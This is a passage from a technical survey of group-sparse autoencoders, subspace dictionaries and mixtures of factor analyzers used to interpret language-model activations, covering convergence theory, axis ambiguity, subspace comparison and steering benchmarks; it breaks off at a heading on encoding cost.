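In *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders*, Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues (2021) analyzed gradient descent on inputs that are sums of contributions from several groups. Their autoencoder uses the decoder's transpose as its encoder and applies a group soft threshold. They proved that training converges to a neighborhood of the true dictionary if the group size is known, the columns within each group are perpendicular, few groups are active, and training starts near that dictionary.

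"Close" is a strict requirement. Let δ be the largest distance between a learned group and its true counterpart, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. In the most favorable case, where all active groups have the same norm and different groups don't overlap, their condition for selecting the right groups becomes

$$\delta \le \frac{1}{2k+1}.$$

This distance is 0.14 for three active groups and 0.024 for twenty, while two unrelated groups of two columns are typically 2 apart. The proof therefore shows how training refines groups that are nearly right, but not how it could find them from a random start.

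In simulations, Theodosis and colleagues started much farther from the true dictionary, with an average correlation of only about 0.15 between a column and its true counterpart. They used 500 groups of two columns in 950 dimensions, with three groups active at a time, and added noise. The group autoencoder still came closer to the true dictionary than a flat one did, and it selected the correct groups.

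Random directions in 950 dimensions typically have a correlation of about 0.03, so starting with a correlation of 0.15 already points each column toward its true counterpart. The researchers chose this start partly to avoid permuted columns, which would have made the learned and true dictionaries hard to compare. It also indicated which columns belong together, the information that Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann had destroyed by shuffling.

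### What the 2026 designs avoid

SASA and the BSFs drop the ReLU, so their codes can be negative and a single group can cover a whole plane. Training therefore no longer favors giving each quarter of a circle its own group. If the encoder has no offset, as in SASA's equations, a point and its negative produce codes of equal norm, so the gate always treats them alike.

The designs differ in what else their losses reward:

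| Design | Columns collapsing onto one direction | Several groups sharing one plane |
|---|---|---|
| Group SAE of Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann | rewarded, until they added the dot-product term | rewarded |
| SASA | no reward for copies, but the penalty trims weak dimensions | penalized |
| Vanilla BSF | no reward | no direct penalty |
| Grassmannian BSF | impossible, because columns stay perpendicular | no direct penalty |
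| Group lasso BSF | rewarded | no direct penalty |

With a hard gate, copies become a disadvantage. Two unit-length copies of a column that reconstruct a vector of length 1 have a code of norm 0.71, so the gate ranks their group below one with perpendicular columns. SASA's nuclear norm gives copies no advantage either, because it depends only on the product of a group's encoder and decoder, which doesn't change when a direction is split between two columns.

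The group lasso BSF keeps the penalty that caused the copying. For a given vector, the penalty is only 71% as large when a group of two puts all its strength into one direction as when it divides that strength evenly between two. This is true whether the decoder's size limit applies to each column or to the whole group. Fel and colleagues soften this incentive by applying the penalty only when more groups are active than they want. The low utilization they measured for this design is consistent with collapse, but the penalty may also have removed dimensions that the concepts didn't need.

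It is unclear how much the signed codes help by themselves. Fel and colleagues improved SMixAE's recovery of artificial features by removing its rectifier, but they changed its selection rule at the same time. The poor TopK results of 2025 are also difficult to reconcile with SASA's successful use of a hard gate on the same layer of GPT-2. SASA has signed codes, normalized inputs and an auxiliary loss for dead units, and any of these could account for the difference.

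A test by Fel and colleagues on artificial sums gives some evidence against duplication. The best vanilla BSF had 256 groups for 128 factors, so it had many to spare. Each activation was a sum of four factors, and k was also 4. The recovery score was high, and it counted only the best-matching group for each factor. If two groups had divided a factor between them, neither could have scored that high, so this kind of duplication must have been rare. The score would not reveal a group shared by several factors, a fault that Jerpelea and Ananthram found in Grassmannian BSFs.

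In language models, SASA reduces duplication but does not eliminate it. One group of the main GPT-2 dictionary holds much of what distinguishes the members of a family. When Dalili and Mahdavi gave the classifier that identifies family members only that group's six coordinates, it was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best flat SAE when limited to six columns.

Eight groups in Mistral-7B respond to month names. Two of them account for 67% of the total norm on those names, and the strongest contains all twelve months in calendar order. In a flat SAE, the top 12 of 77 columns account for only 28% of the total activation.

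Dalili and Mahdavi also took the group that best detected months and removed its subspace from Mistral-7B's activation at prompts where a month name was likely to come next. The probability of a month name fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. In the same test for weekdays, the probability fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a control group for the same concept lowered the probability by no more than two percentage points, so the best-detecting group clearly matters most. The remaining probability could come from other groups that carry the same concept, but the model can also still use context from earlier tokens, which the intervention did not change.

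## Arbitrary axes inside a group

The month and weekday interventions removed a group's whole subspace, so the choice of axes within it didn't affect their results. That choice does change the individual coordinates of a code, and the training loss puts little or no constraint on the axes.

Let Q be any rotation or reflection of b dimensions, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. If the code turns by Q and the decoder columns turn to match, then

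$$(D_g Q^\top)(Q z_g) = D_g z_g, \qquad \|Q z_g\| = \|z_g\| .$$

A linear encoder produces the new code simply by using $QE_g$ and $Qe_g$ in place of $E_g$ and $e_g$. The group's contribution and norm stay the same, so the gate makes the same choices. For group 1 of the four-dimensional example in the first section, a 45-degree rotation gives:

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
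| Code | (0.60, −0.80) | (0.99, −0.14) |
| Norm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contribution | (0.60, −0.80, 0, 0) | (0.60, −0.80, 0, 0) |

In the original axes the second coordinate is the larger one. In the rotated axes it is close to zero.

A group of dimension b has b(b − 1)/2 independent angles of this kind. That is one for b = 2, three for b = 3 and 15 for b = 6. SASA requires every decoder column to have length one, which removes some of these angles because rotating columns that aren't perpendicular changes their lengths. At b = 6, this typically leaves ten free angles per group. Shafran and colleagues point out that the mixture of factor analyzers has the same freedom.

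### Stretching a group changes what the gate selects

Reconstruction alone leaves even more freedom, because any invertible matrix A can replace Q, since $(D_g A^{-1})(A z_g) = D_g z_g$. This freedom has b² dimensions, or 36 at b = 6, and includes stretching and shearing as well as rotation. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) studied it in a linear autoencoder, which amounts to a single group that is always active.

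In a dictionary with a norm gate, stretching a group's code can change which groups are selected. Group 2 of the earlier example has the code (0.10, 0.20) and a norm of 0.22, so the gate selects group 1 instead. Multiplying group 2's encoder by five and dividing its decoder by five leaves its contribution at (0, 0, 0.1, 0.2) but raises its norm to 1.12. With k = 1, the gate now selects group 2, and the squared error rises from 0.05 to 1.00. The loss doesn't directly reward a group for this, because no gradient passes through the gate's choice. But a group whose norm drifts upward is selected over groups that would explain more of the input.

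Fixing the length of each column prevents this uniform scaling but not shearing. Suppose a group's contributions have length 1 and are spread evenly around a circle, and its two unit-length columns are φ degrees apart. The root-mean-square norm of its codes is then 1/sin φ, which is 1.00 for perpendicular columns, 1.15 at 60 degrees and 2.9 at 20 degrees. Nearly parallel columns need large coefficients of opposite sign to reach points roughly perpendicular to both. They therefore raise the group's norm on average, even though exact copies lower it.

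The vanilla BSF requires $\|D_g\|_F \le 1$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. When contributions are spread evenly over the subspace, this limit makes the codes at least √b times as long as the contributions, and exactly √b times when the columns are perpendicular and equally long and $\|D_g\|_F = 1$. The limit sets no maximum on the codes' length.

A penalty can also remove the stretching freedom, depending on what it applies to. Kunin and colleagues compared a squared penalty on the product of decoder and encoder with separate squared penalties on the two matrices. The penalty on the product leaves the full freedom, because A and its inverse cancel in the product. Separate penalties leave only rotations and reflections, and they make the encoder the transpose of the decoder at every critical point.

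SASA's nuclear norm applies to the product of $D_g$ and $E_g$, so it doesn't prevent stretching. Dalili and Mahdavi note that the nuclear norm equals the smallest possible value of $\tfrac12(\|D_g\|_F^2 + \|E_g\|_F^2)$ over all pairs with the same product. If the decoder columns were not required to have unit length, penalizing that sum directly would therefore shrink unneeded dimensions in the same way and also fix the scale of the codes. They did not use this form of weight decay in training.

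### Perpendicular columns and a tied encoder

The Grassmannian BSF prevents stretching by using perpendicular unit columns and a tied encoder, $\gamma D_g^\top$, where γ is the shared scale factor. A matrix A that keeps the columns perpendicular and of unit length can only be a rotation or reflection. The norm of a code is γ times the length of the activation's projection onto the subspace, so a group can raise its norm only by turning its subspace toward the activation.

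For d = 768 and b = 3, an unconstrained decoder has 2,304 numbers per group. Requiring perpendicular unit columns leaves 2,298 free. Of those, 2,295 specify the subspace and the other three are the rotation angles.

Each gradient step pushes the columns slightly away from perpendicular, so they have to be corrected during training. Fel and colleagues use a QR decomposition, which works through the columns in order. It rescales the first column to length one, then subtracts from the second the part that lies along the first and rescales what remains. It continues in the same way through the remaining columns. The corrected columns span the same subspace. The columns drift slowly enough that one correction every 20 steps was enough. The first column keeps its direction while later ones turn, so the final axes depend partly on the order in which the columns are stored.

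These constraints don't help when subspaces overlap. The four-dimensional example is a small Grassmannian dictionary with γ = 1, and raising k to 2 still increased the error. A free encoder could learn to avoid that error, but a tied encoder can avoid it only by moving a subspace.

### Do flat directions slow training?

Rotating a group's axes changes its weights but not the loss. A model can still fit well despite such flat directions. Kunin and colleagues proved that a linear autoencoder has no bad local minima, with or without the penalties they studied. Every critical point that isn't a global minimum has a direction in which the loss falls, so gradient descent reaches a global minimum with a small enough learning rate and enough training. It finds the subspace spanned by the strongest principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, but not the components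 themselves.

Kunin and colleagues began their work after an earlier paper reported that a linear autoencoder recovers the components. That paper's code turned out to use weight decay, which penalizes each matrix separately. With this penalty, the components are the left singular vectors of the trained decoder, provided their variances differ. The decoder's columns can still be any rotation of the components.

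The columns themselves line up with the components only if the loss treats coordinates unequally. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) analyzes two ways to do this. One gives each coordinate a different L2 penalty, so that the least-penalized coordinate takes the strongest component. The other, nested dropout, switches off all coordinates after a randomly chosen one, which forces the early coordinates to carry the most information. Both have the ordered components as their optimum, up to sign, but gradient descent finds the right subspace quickly and then turns the axes very slowly, along a narrow valley where the loss hardly changes. Training therefore looks finished from the loss curve while the axes are still turning.

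The condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the gentlest curvature at the optimum, determines how slowly plain gradient descent converges. Bao and colleagues derived lower bounds on it. The table shows these bounds for variances evenly spaced between 4 and 1.

| Dimension b | Unequal L2 penalties | Nested dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 43 |
| 6 | 45 | 267 |
| 16 | 473 | 2,400 |

These bounds assume the best settings, which would require knowing the variances in advance. In experiments with 1,000-dimensional artificial data, both methods failed to align the axes within 50,000 passes through the data when the autoencoder had many latent dimensions. The Adam optimizer sped them up but didn't prevent the failures.

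The problem should be milder for groups of two to four dimensions, unless their variances are nearly equal. If the strongest axis of a three-dimensional group has only 10% more variance than the weakest, the bound for nested dropout rises from 43 to 352. Bao and colleagues found a faster method, which adds a small rotation to each update based on the correlations between coordinates. But there is little reason to find a group dictionary's components during training, because we can compute them afterward by decomposing a b × b matrix for each group.

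Only part of this theory applies to a dictionary with many groups. Rotations within a group still leave the loss exactly unchanged if the rest of the loss depends only on norms and contributions. SASA's auxiliary loss is an exception because it ranks single coordinates by their signed values. Stretching leaves the loss unchanged only until it changes which groups the gate selects, and then the loss jumps. The guarantee against bad local minima no longer holds. The two shuffled circles of the previous section were stuck because their columns were in the wrong groups, and rotating within a group can't fix that.

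### Measurements that depend on the axes

Arbitrary axes are a much bigger problem for interpretation. A coordinate that points at Monday in one run may point between Monday and Tuesday in the next, even if both runs learned the same circle equally well. The label "Monday" would therefore apply only to the axes from one run.

The first-letter absorption scores for SASA can depend on how the axes inside a group are oriented, because Dalili and Mahdavi followed the original benchmark and scored single coordinates, including those inside groups. The benchmark first selects a letter's main coordinates, adding another only if it improves a detection score by more than 0.03. It then measures how much of the letter's signal other coordinates carry. Suppose a letter occupies one direction in a two-dimensional group and nothing else varies there. The group represents the letter completely whichever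 way its axes point. If one axis points along the letter's direction, one coordinate carries the whole signal and absorption is zero. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, each coordinate carries half the signal. Either coordinate alone detects the letter perfectly, so the benchmark selects only one and can count the other as absorbing 50% of the signal.

SASA's mean score was 11.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points across three seeds, so averaging over letters seems to even out the differences between runs. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias that all runs share, and in this example the bias makes SASA look worse. For the ten concept families, Dalili and Mahdavi scored each group's whole contribution instead, so the result doesn't depend on the axes.

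Rotating a group's axes doesn't change norms, contributions or ranks, and a linear classifier that uses all of the group's coordinates can compensate for the rotation. Stretching the axes can distort the ranks if researchers compute them from codes, as Fel and colleagues did. Contributions spread evenly around a circle should have a stable rank of 2, but if the group's columns are 60 degrees apart, the codes have variances in the ratio 3 to 1 and a stable rank of 1.33. This distortion can't occur in the Grassmannian BSF, and the vanilla BSF had similar utilization at b = 16, so the distortion was probably small there.

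Description length is also sensitive to the scale of the codes, because its code term doesn't correct for the length of the decoder columns. Under the vanilla BSF's size limit, codes at b = 3 are at least 1.73 times as long as evenly spread contributions. A factor of 1.73 can add as much as 0.79 bits per coordinate, or 38 bits per activation at k = 16, without conveying more information. At b = 1 the limit adds no extra bits. This could partly explain why the vanilla design favored smaller groups than the Grassmannian one. Fel and colleagues attribute the difference to the vanilla design's freedom to spread structure across its columns.

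### Comparing subspaces between runs

Researchers usually compare two flat SAEs by looking for pairs of columns with a high cosine similarity. This fails for groups because two runs can learn the same subspace with different axes. If two runs learn the same plane with axes 45 degrees apart, no pair of columns has a cosine above 0.71. In three dimensions, an axis of one run can have a cosine of only 0.58 with every axis of the other.

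Principal angles compare the subspaces themselves. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until there are b angles. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, the singular values of $U_1^\top U_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles. If every cosine is 1, the subspaces are identical.

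Two pairs of planes can have the same mean squared cosine of their principal angles but overlap differently. In the four-dimensional example, groups 1 and 3 share no direction, and both of their principal angles are 45 degrees. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have angles of 0 and 90 degrees. The mean squared cosine is 0.5 for both pairs. Bao and colleagues used one minus this mean as their distance between subspaces, and measured the alignment of the axes separately.

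Dalili and Mahdavi used the largest cosine to look for overlap between groups within a single run. Among the 500 most active groups of a GPT-2 dictionary with b = 6, the median over all pairs was 0.131, close to what random subspaces of that size would give. Only about 200 pairs (0.16%) exceeded 0.5, but that is far more than chance would produce. The largest cosine is sensitive to shared directions, but it would be too lenient for matching two runs, since it equals 1 whenever two subspaces share even one line.

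Comparing runs also requires ignoring dimensions that a group barely uses. If two groups represent the same three-dimensional concept but each has three further, unrelated columns, their mean squared cosine is only about 0.5. Dalili and Mahdavi avoided this within their run by keeping only the directions that explain 90% of the variance in each group's contributions. Two groups can span the same subspace and still fire on different inputs, so their firing has to be compared separately. Once two groups match, a standard calculation finds the rotation that best aligns their columns, and labels from one run can then carry over to the other.

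### Choosing axes after training

Fel and colleagues fit principal components to each group's contributions over the inputs on which the group fires. Using contributions instead of codes removes the effect of stretching as well as rotation. The components run from the strongest variation within a concept to the weakest, though their signs are arbitrary. For images, they display the first three coordinates as red, green and blue, so that a patch's color shows where it lies within the concept.

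This procedure fails when variances are equal. On a uniform circle, every pair of perpendicular axes captures the same variance, so the components depend on sampling noise. The same is true of seven equally common weekdays spaced evenly around a ring. If the variances are slightly unequal, say 0.51 and 0.49, a thousand samples barely constrain the axes, and placing them to within five degrees takes about 41,000. When some weekdays are more common than others, the axes reflect how often each appears in the text.

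For a circle, arbitrary axes do little harm, because the order of the days and the distances between them are the same in any axes, and only the starting point of the angle is arbitrary. Equal variances do more harm when a group contains several unrelated straight-line features, as Jerpelea and Ananthram found in some Grassmannian groups. Those features have natural axes, which principal components can miss. If the features seldom occur together, rotating the codes to minimize their average L1 norm would find the axes, since that norm is smallest for codes that lie along an axis. On a uniform circle, the average norm would be the same for every rotation, which is correct because the circle has no natural axes.

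A ReLU on the codes also breaks the symmetry, because rotating a non-negative code can make some coordinates negative. But it confines the group to a cone. If the columns are perpendicular, this cone covers a quarter of the directions at b = 2 and only one in 64 at b = 6. The ReLU also doesn't give a circle meaningful axes, because the boundaries between the groups that share the circle can lie anywhere.

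When researchers know what varies, they can use that variable to choose the axes. Fel and colleagues used the curve's orientation to derive the planes for the curve group in InceptionV1. Since such a decomposition can fit any response, they checked whether noise alone could produce the second and third planes. They gave the same group an input with only the basic circle and random noise of matching strength. The second and third planes then each held 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% for the real responses.

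Most concepts have no such known variable, and some may have no separate axes. In the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional grid to the curved cloud of contributions from single groups with b = 16. Moving across the grid changed the generated images smoothly, but neither axis had an interpretable meaning.

Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace does not automatically give it interpretable coordinates. They often had to inspect SASA's groups by hand to interpret them, and leave finding meaningful coordinates to future work.

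## Mixtures and nonlinear experts

SASA and the BSFs model an activation as a sum of contributions from several groups. The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) instead models each activation as coming from a single region of activation space. Each MFA unit therefore has a location as well as a subspace, and the location has to be learned during training.

### Training a mixture

In the version that Shafran and colleagues trained, the probability density of an activation x is

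$$p(x) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \pi_g\, \mathcal{N}\big(x \mid \mu_g,\; W_g W_g^\top + \Psi\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu, C)$ is a Gaussian density with centre μ and covariance C. The weights $\pi_g$ add up to 1 and give the share of activations that come from each region. The covariance has two parts. $W_g W_g^\top$ describes variation within the region's b-dimensional subspace, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances that all regions share. The loss is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training activations, and gradient descent adjusts centres, subspaces, weights and noise together.

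The responsibility of a region is its share of the density at x:

$$R_g(x) = \frac{\pi_g\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_g, W_g W_g^\top + \Psi)}{p(x)} .$$

To reconstruct an activation, the model finds the best-fitting point in each region, $\mu_g + W_g \hat z_g$, where $\hat z_g$ is a least-squares code shrunk slightly toward zero. It then averages these points, weighted by the responsibilities.

Every region gets a training signal from every activation, in proportion to the region's responsibility, because there is no hard gate. In practice, nearly all of the signal goes to one region, because small differences in fit add up over thousands of dimensions. In Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096, if two regions are equally common but one has a 1% larger squared error relative to the noise, their log densities differ by about ½ × 4,096 × 0.01 ≈ 20.5. The worse region then has a responsibility of about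 1 in 800 million. Measurements by Fel and colleagues are consistent with this. They found that keeping only the most responsible region hardly changed how much variance an MFA explained.

A region that starts far from the data therefore learns almost nothing, much like a dead group, so the starting centres matter. Shafran and colleagues ran K-means, a clustering algorithm, on 4 million activations and started each region at the centre of one cluster. They also tried two simpler ways of choosing the centres.

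| Starting centres | Steps to converge | Distance between learned centres (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen activations | 26,136 | 144 ± 106 |
| K-means | 28,008 | 108 ± 65 |
| Random vectors | 38,880 | 72 ± 10 |

Starting the centres at random vectors often led to poor solutions in which the centres were all about equally far apart. Starting them at randomly chosen activations gave the fastest convergence, but to a worse likelihood than starting with K-means. Random activations are still easier to use on very large datasets because K-means is slow. Shafran and colleagues suggest redrawing any starting points that fall close together.

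This comparison doesn't count regions that end up with almost no activations. Such regions are still possible, although the shared noise Ψ prevents one classic failure of Gaussian mixtures, in which a region shrinks onto a single activation and its density there grows without limit. No region can be narrower than Ψ, and Ψ has to stay large enough for the activations in all the other regions. Training used 100 million activations from the Pile, a large collection of text, so each of the 32,000 regions had an average of 3,125 activations for learning its centre and ten directions. K-means had only 125 activations per centre.

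Shafran and colleagues gave every region the same rank, b = 10, for simplicity. They chose 10 as a compromise between capturing the main local variation and keeping large runs feasible. A conservative rank also helps to avoid directions that the data barely determine. The researchers varied the number of regions, training mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions at two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, for 12 mixtures in all.

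### What more regions add

Some regions are narrow. One in Llama covers uses of the token "National", and its directions separate sports leagues from government bodies and historic registers. Others are broad, such as one covering film genres. Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label samples of regions from every mixture and found that the share of narrow ones grew with G in both models. The shift was large in Gemma, but most Llama regions were still broad at G = 32,000.

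The directions inside the regions also changed, from mostly separating forms, such as capitalization and punctuation, toward separating meanings. The direction labels are less reliable than the region labels. Human annotators agreed perfectly on which regions were broad, but their mean Cohen's κ for the directions was only 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

The mixtures still tile broader concepts, but with several neighboring ten-dimensional regions instead of single directions. For 670 regions from mixtures with 8,000 regions, GPT-5-mini judged whether each of the three nearest regions shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Happiness and surprise, for example, have separate regions within a neighborhood of emotions.

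Adding regions reduces the reconstruction error slowly. The table gives the mean squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia, with public SAEs and K-means for comparison. K-means replaces each activation with its nearest centre.

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
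| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The subspaces help, since 1,000 regions with ten directions each did at least as well as 32,000 centres without directions at every layer. But at layer 6 of Gemma, using 32 times as many regions reduced the error by only 27%. If that rate continued, halving the error would require about 2,000 times as many regions.

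Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs reconstruct better in every setting, but their results include two exceptions. At layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture reconstructed slightly better than the SAE, even though it describes each activation with essentially one centre and ten coordinates. At layer 8 of Llama, all three mixtures had less than a quarter of the SAE's error. Even K-means with 1,000 centres had less than a third of the SAE's error there, which is so implausible that there was probably a problem with the SAE or the scaling of its inputs.

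### Localization and steering

The localization test measures whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a particular variable, so that changing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. Three of the variables are an entity's continent, country and language. The fourth is a pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For both MFA and SAEs, a mask learned from labeled examples selects which units to change. DAS, the strongest supervised method, uses the labels to learn the relevant subspace directly.

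| Variable | Gemma: SAE | MFA | DAS | Llama: SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer pointer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on all four variables in both models. For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained separate mixtures with 25 to 250 regions on the benchmark's own training data, instead of using the large mixtures described above. The results therefore provide little evidence about how MFA performs with 32,000 regions.

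It is also unclear how much the mixture contributes to the results on entity attributes. A single factor analyzer, which has one subspace for all activations, matched MFA on them. On Gemma, the mixture's centres without its subspaces also came within about a point of MFA. The answer pointer gives much better evidence for local structure. Gemma's accuracy on it fell from 80% to 39% without the local subspaces, and to 35% with a single factor analyzer.

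For steering, Shafran and colleagues used the large mixtures and moved the activation part of the way toward a region's centre:

$$x \;\to\; (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_g .$$

With an SAE, they added a multiple of one column instead. The model then continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini scored how well the text matched the unit's description and how fluent it was. Each unit got the combined score from its best steering strength. They tested 250 randomly chosen units per method at each layer. MFA's median score was roughly double that of the SAEs on Gemma and, except at layer 8, about a third higher on Llama.

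MFA's advantage came from matching the description, since its text was slightly less fluent on average. Its descriptions were written for the MFA study, while the SAE's came from a public website for SAE features, so better descriptions could account for part of the gap. On a separate sample of 100 units at layer 18 of Gemma, the mean scores were much closer, at 0.24 for MFA and 0.195 for the SAE. Describing the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

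More regions didn't consistently improve steering. Shafran and colleagues suspect that extra regions mainly split broad concepts into narrower ones, which are just as easy to steer toward. The test used only the regions' centres, so plain K-means might have done as well.

### Choosing one region or adding several groups

Suppose 20 features are independently present or absent, and each one that is present adds its own vector to the activation. A mixture with one region per combination of features needs $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 regions. A group dictionary needs only 20 groups, because it can add the vectors of the features that are present. If each feature is present half the time, 100 million activations provide about 95 examples per region but 50 million per group.

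An MFA needs fewer regions than it would if each region were a single point. A region with ten dimensions can represent ten of the features as variation around its centre, so only the other ten have to distinguish one region from another, and $2^{10}$ = 1,024 regions are enough. In general, G regions of dimension b can cover about $b + \log_2 G$ independent features of this kind, which is 25 for the largest mixtures. Each further feature requires another dimension in every region or twice as many regions, so going from 1,000 regions to 32,000 adds only five features.

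A mixture handles rare features more easily because most combinations hardly ever occur. If each of the 20 features is present only 10% of the time, the 6,196 combinations of up to four features cover 96% of activations. But real dictionaries have many more than 20 features, and choosing four features from 128 gives 10.7 million combinations.

Even with enough regions, no single unit represents a feature. In the first example, each feature is present in half of the million regions, so a researcher would have to find 524,288 regions to locate it. Steering toward a centre also moves the activation toward a whole combination of features, including those the researcher wanted to leave alone.

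Averaging the regions' reconstructions can't replace adding them. Take two regions centred at zero, one varying along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1). The activation (1, 1) fits both equally well, so each gets a responsibility of one half. Averaging their reconstructions gives about (0.5, 0.5), while adding them would give (1, 1). Fel and colleagues explain that responsibilities express uncertainty about which region produced the activation, rather than indicating that two features are present together.

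### The synthetic test

Fel and colleagues tested this difference by running the BSFs on artificial data in which every activation is the sum of points from four of the 128 factors. Bhalla and colleagues call this model an additive mixture of manifolds, although it is a sum rather than a mixture. Fel and colleagues scaled all factors to the same average strength and added no noise.

SMixAE and MFA were run on the same data as the BSFs and scored the same way. Each method was trained on 300,000 activations, with its best settings chosen by a sweep.

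| Method | Variance recovered per factor | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| BSFs (three designs) | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Flat TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

MFA did worst, below even the flat SAE, and its reconstructions of whole activations explained at most about 47% of the variance. A region that captured only one of four equally strong factors would explain 25%. MFA's regions presumably exceeded that because they could span parts of several factors and some factors are stronger than others in a given activation.

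To repair MFA, Fel and colleagues kept its learned subspaces and discarded the responsibilities. For each activation, they selected the k subspaces that fitted best and found the combination of points in them with the smallest squared error. They also describe an optional last step of brief further training as a group dictionary. Recovery rose from 0.38 to 0.88, which suggests that MFA had found useful subspaces even though no factor ever appeared alone in its training data. It had failed mainly in how it combined them. The repaired version is no longer a probability model of the data, and Fel and colleagues present it only as a heuristic.

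These data were made to fit the BSFs, and data with one cluster per activation would have favored MFA. The test measures what happens when activations are sums, but it can't show whether activations in Llama or Gemma are sums.

### What a nonlinear encoder adds

Francel's SMixAE does add its experts together, so its lower score has a different cause. According to Fel and colleagues, Francel had already noted that SMixAE failed on this kind of task. To repair it, Fel and colleagues removed the leaky ReLU and selected the top k experts for each activation instead of selecting experts across a batch.

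The new selection rule probably accounts for some of the rise from 0.71 to 0.85, because it selects four experts for every activation and every activation in this test contains exactly four factors. Selection across a batch can give one activation three experts and another five, and the one with three must miss a factor. That flexibility could help on real text, where the number of concepts probably varies.

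The objection that a rectifier confines codes to a cone applies only loosely to SMixAE, where the leaky ReLU comes before the projection to the code, so the code itself can still have any sign. An expert can even imitate a linear encoder. If φ is a leaky ReLU with slope s for negative values, two hidden units with opposite weights give

$$\varphi(u) - \varphi(-u) = (1+s)\,u ,$$

which is linear in u. This takes two hidden units for each coordinate of the code, and training has to discover the pairing.

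Until it does, selection by norm treats opposite points unequally. With a slope of 0.01, a hidden unit without an offset responds 100 times as strongly to a point as to its negative. Half of a line or circle can then produce a much smaller code than the other half, and the gate may select the expert only for the half with the larger code. A linear encoder without offsets gives a point and its negative codes of equal norm from the start.

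Sums make the problem worse, because a nonlinear hidden unit's response to several factors together is not the sum of its responses to each. Suppose one factor contributes 1 to a hidden unit, and another contributes 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability. A linear unit outputs 2.5 or −0.5, which averages to the correct value of 1. A leaky ReLU outputs 2.5 or −0.005, which averages to about 1.25. The interference no longer cancels out, so an expert's estimate of one concept depends systematically on which others are present.

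Nonlinear experts also have more settings to choose and fewer tools for controlling the result. Each expert needs a hidden width as well as a code dimension b, and SASA's nuclear-norm penalty doesn't apply directly because no single matrix maps an activation to a nonlinear expert's contribution.

A nonlinear encoder doesn't let an expert represent more with the same b. Fel and colleagues describe the decoder as two matrices, one for the expert and one that all experts share. If there is no nonlinearity between them, each expert's contributions still lie in a flat subspace of at most b dimensions, and a circle still needs two coordinates. A nonlinear encoder could improve selection by learning to ignore inputs that only partly overlap with an expert's concept.

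Representing a circle with one number would require a nonlinear decoder as well. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) studies autoencoders with deep encoders and decoders, and reports that they estimate manifold dimension better than sparse or variational autoencoders of the same capacity. But the theory covers data spread over a union of manifolds, where each data point lies on one manifold, as in a mixture. It doesn't solve the problem of separating a sum of points from several manifolds.

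### Where regions are the better unit

Some properties of an activation are mutually exclusive. A token can't be both "National" and "Developing", so a model that assigns each activation to one region suits token identity well. The narrow regions in Gemma follow this pattern. But tense, topic and tone can occur in any combination, and a sum describes them with far fewer units than separate regions would.

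Features that could combine freely may occur in only a few combinations. Text about vascular surgery brings many concepts together, and one region in Llama covers catheters, needles and injections. That region may be more useful than a list of separate features to a researcher who wants to know what kind of context the model is processing.

Regions also give shorter explanations. An MFA describes an activation by a centre and a position around it, whereas SAEs often need many columns. Shafran and colleagues compared 50 activations per method, weighting each part of a decomposition by its length, and found that the interpretable share was 96% for MFA and 29% for SAEs. The figures aren't fully comparable, because graduate students judged whether an MFA position belonged to a coherent local cluster, while a language model judged whether each SAE column's existing description fitted the context.

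An MFA has to assign every activation to some region, including activations unlike any in its training data. Shafran and colleagues warn that such an activation goes to the nearest region even if none fits, and that adding regions may not fix this. The responsibilities sum to 1 for every activation, so they don't show the poor fit, but the density p(x) would be unusually low. Neither a flat SAE nor a group dictionary provides such a density.

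## The cost of encoding and selecting

In a large dictionary, comparing each activation with every unit takes more arithmetic than any other step.

### Operations and memory for one token

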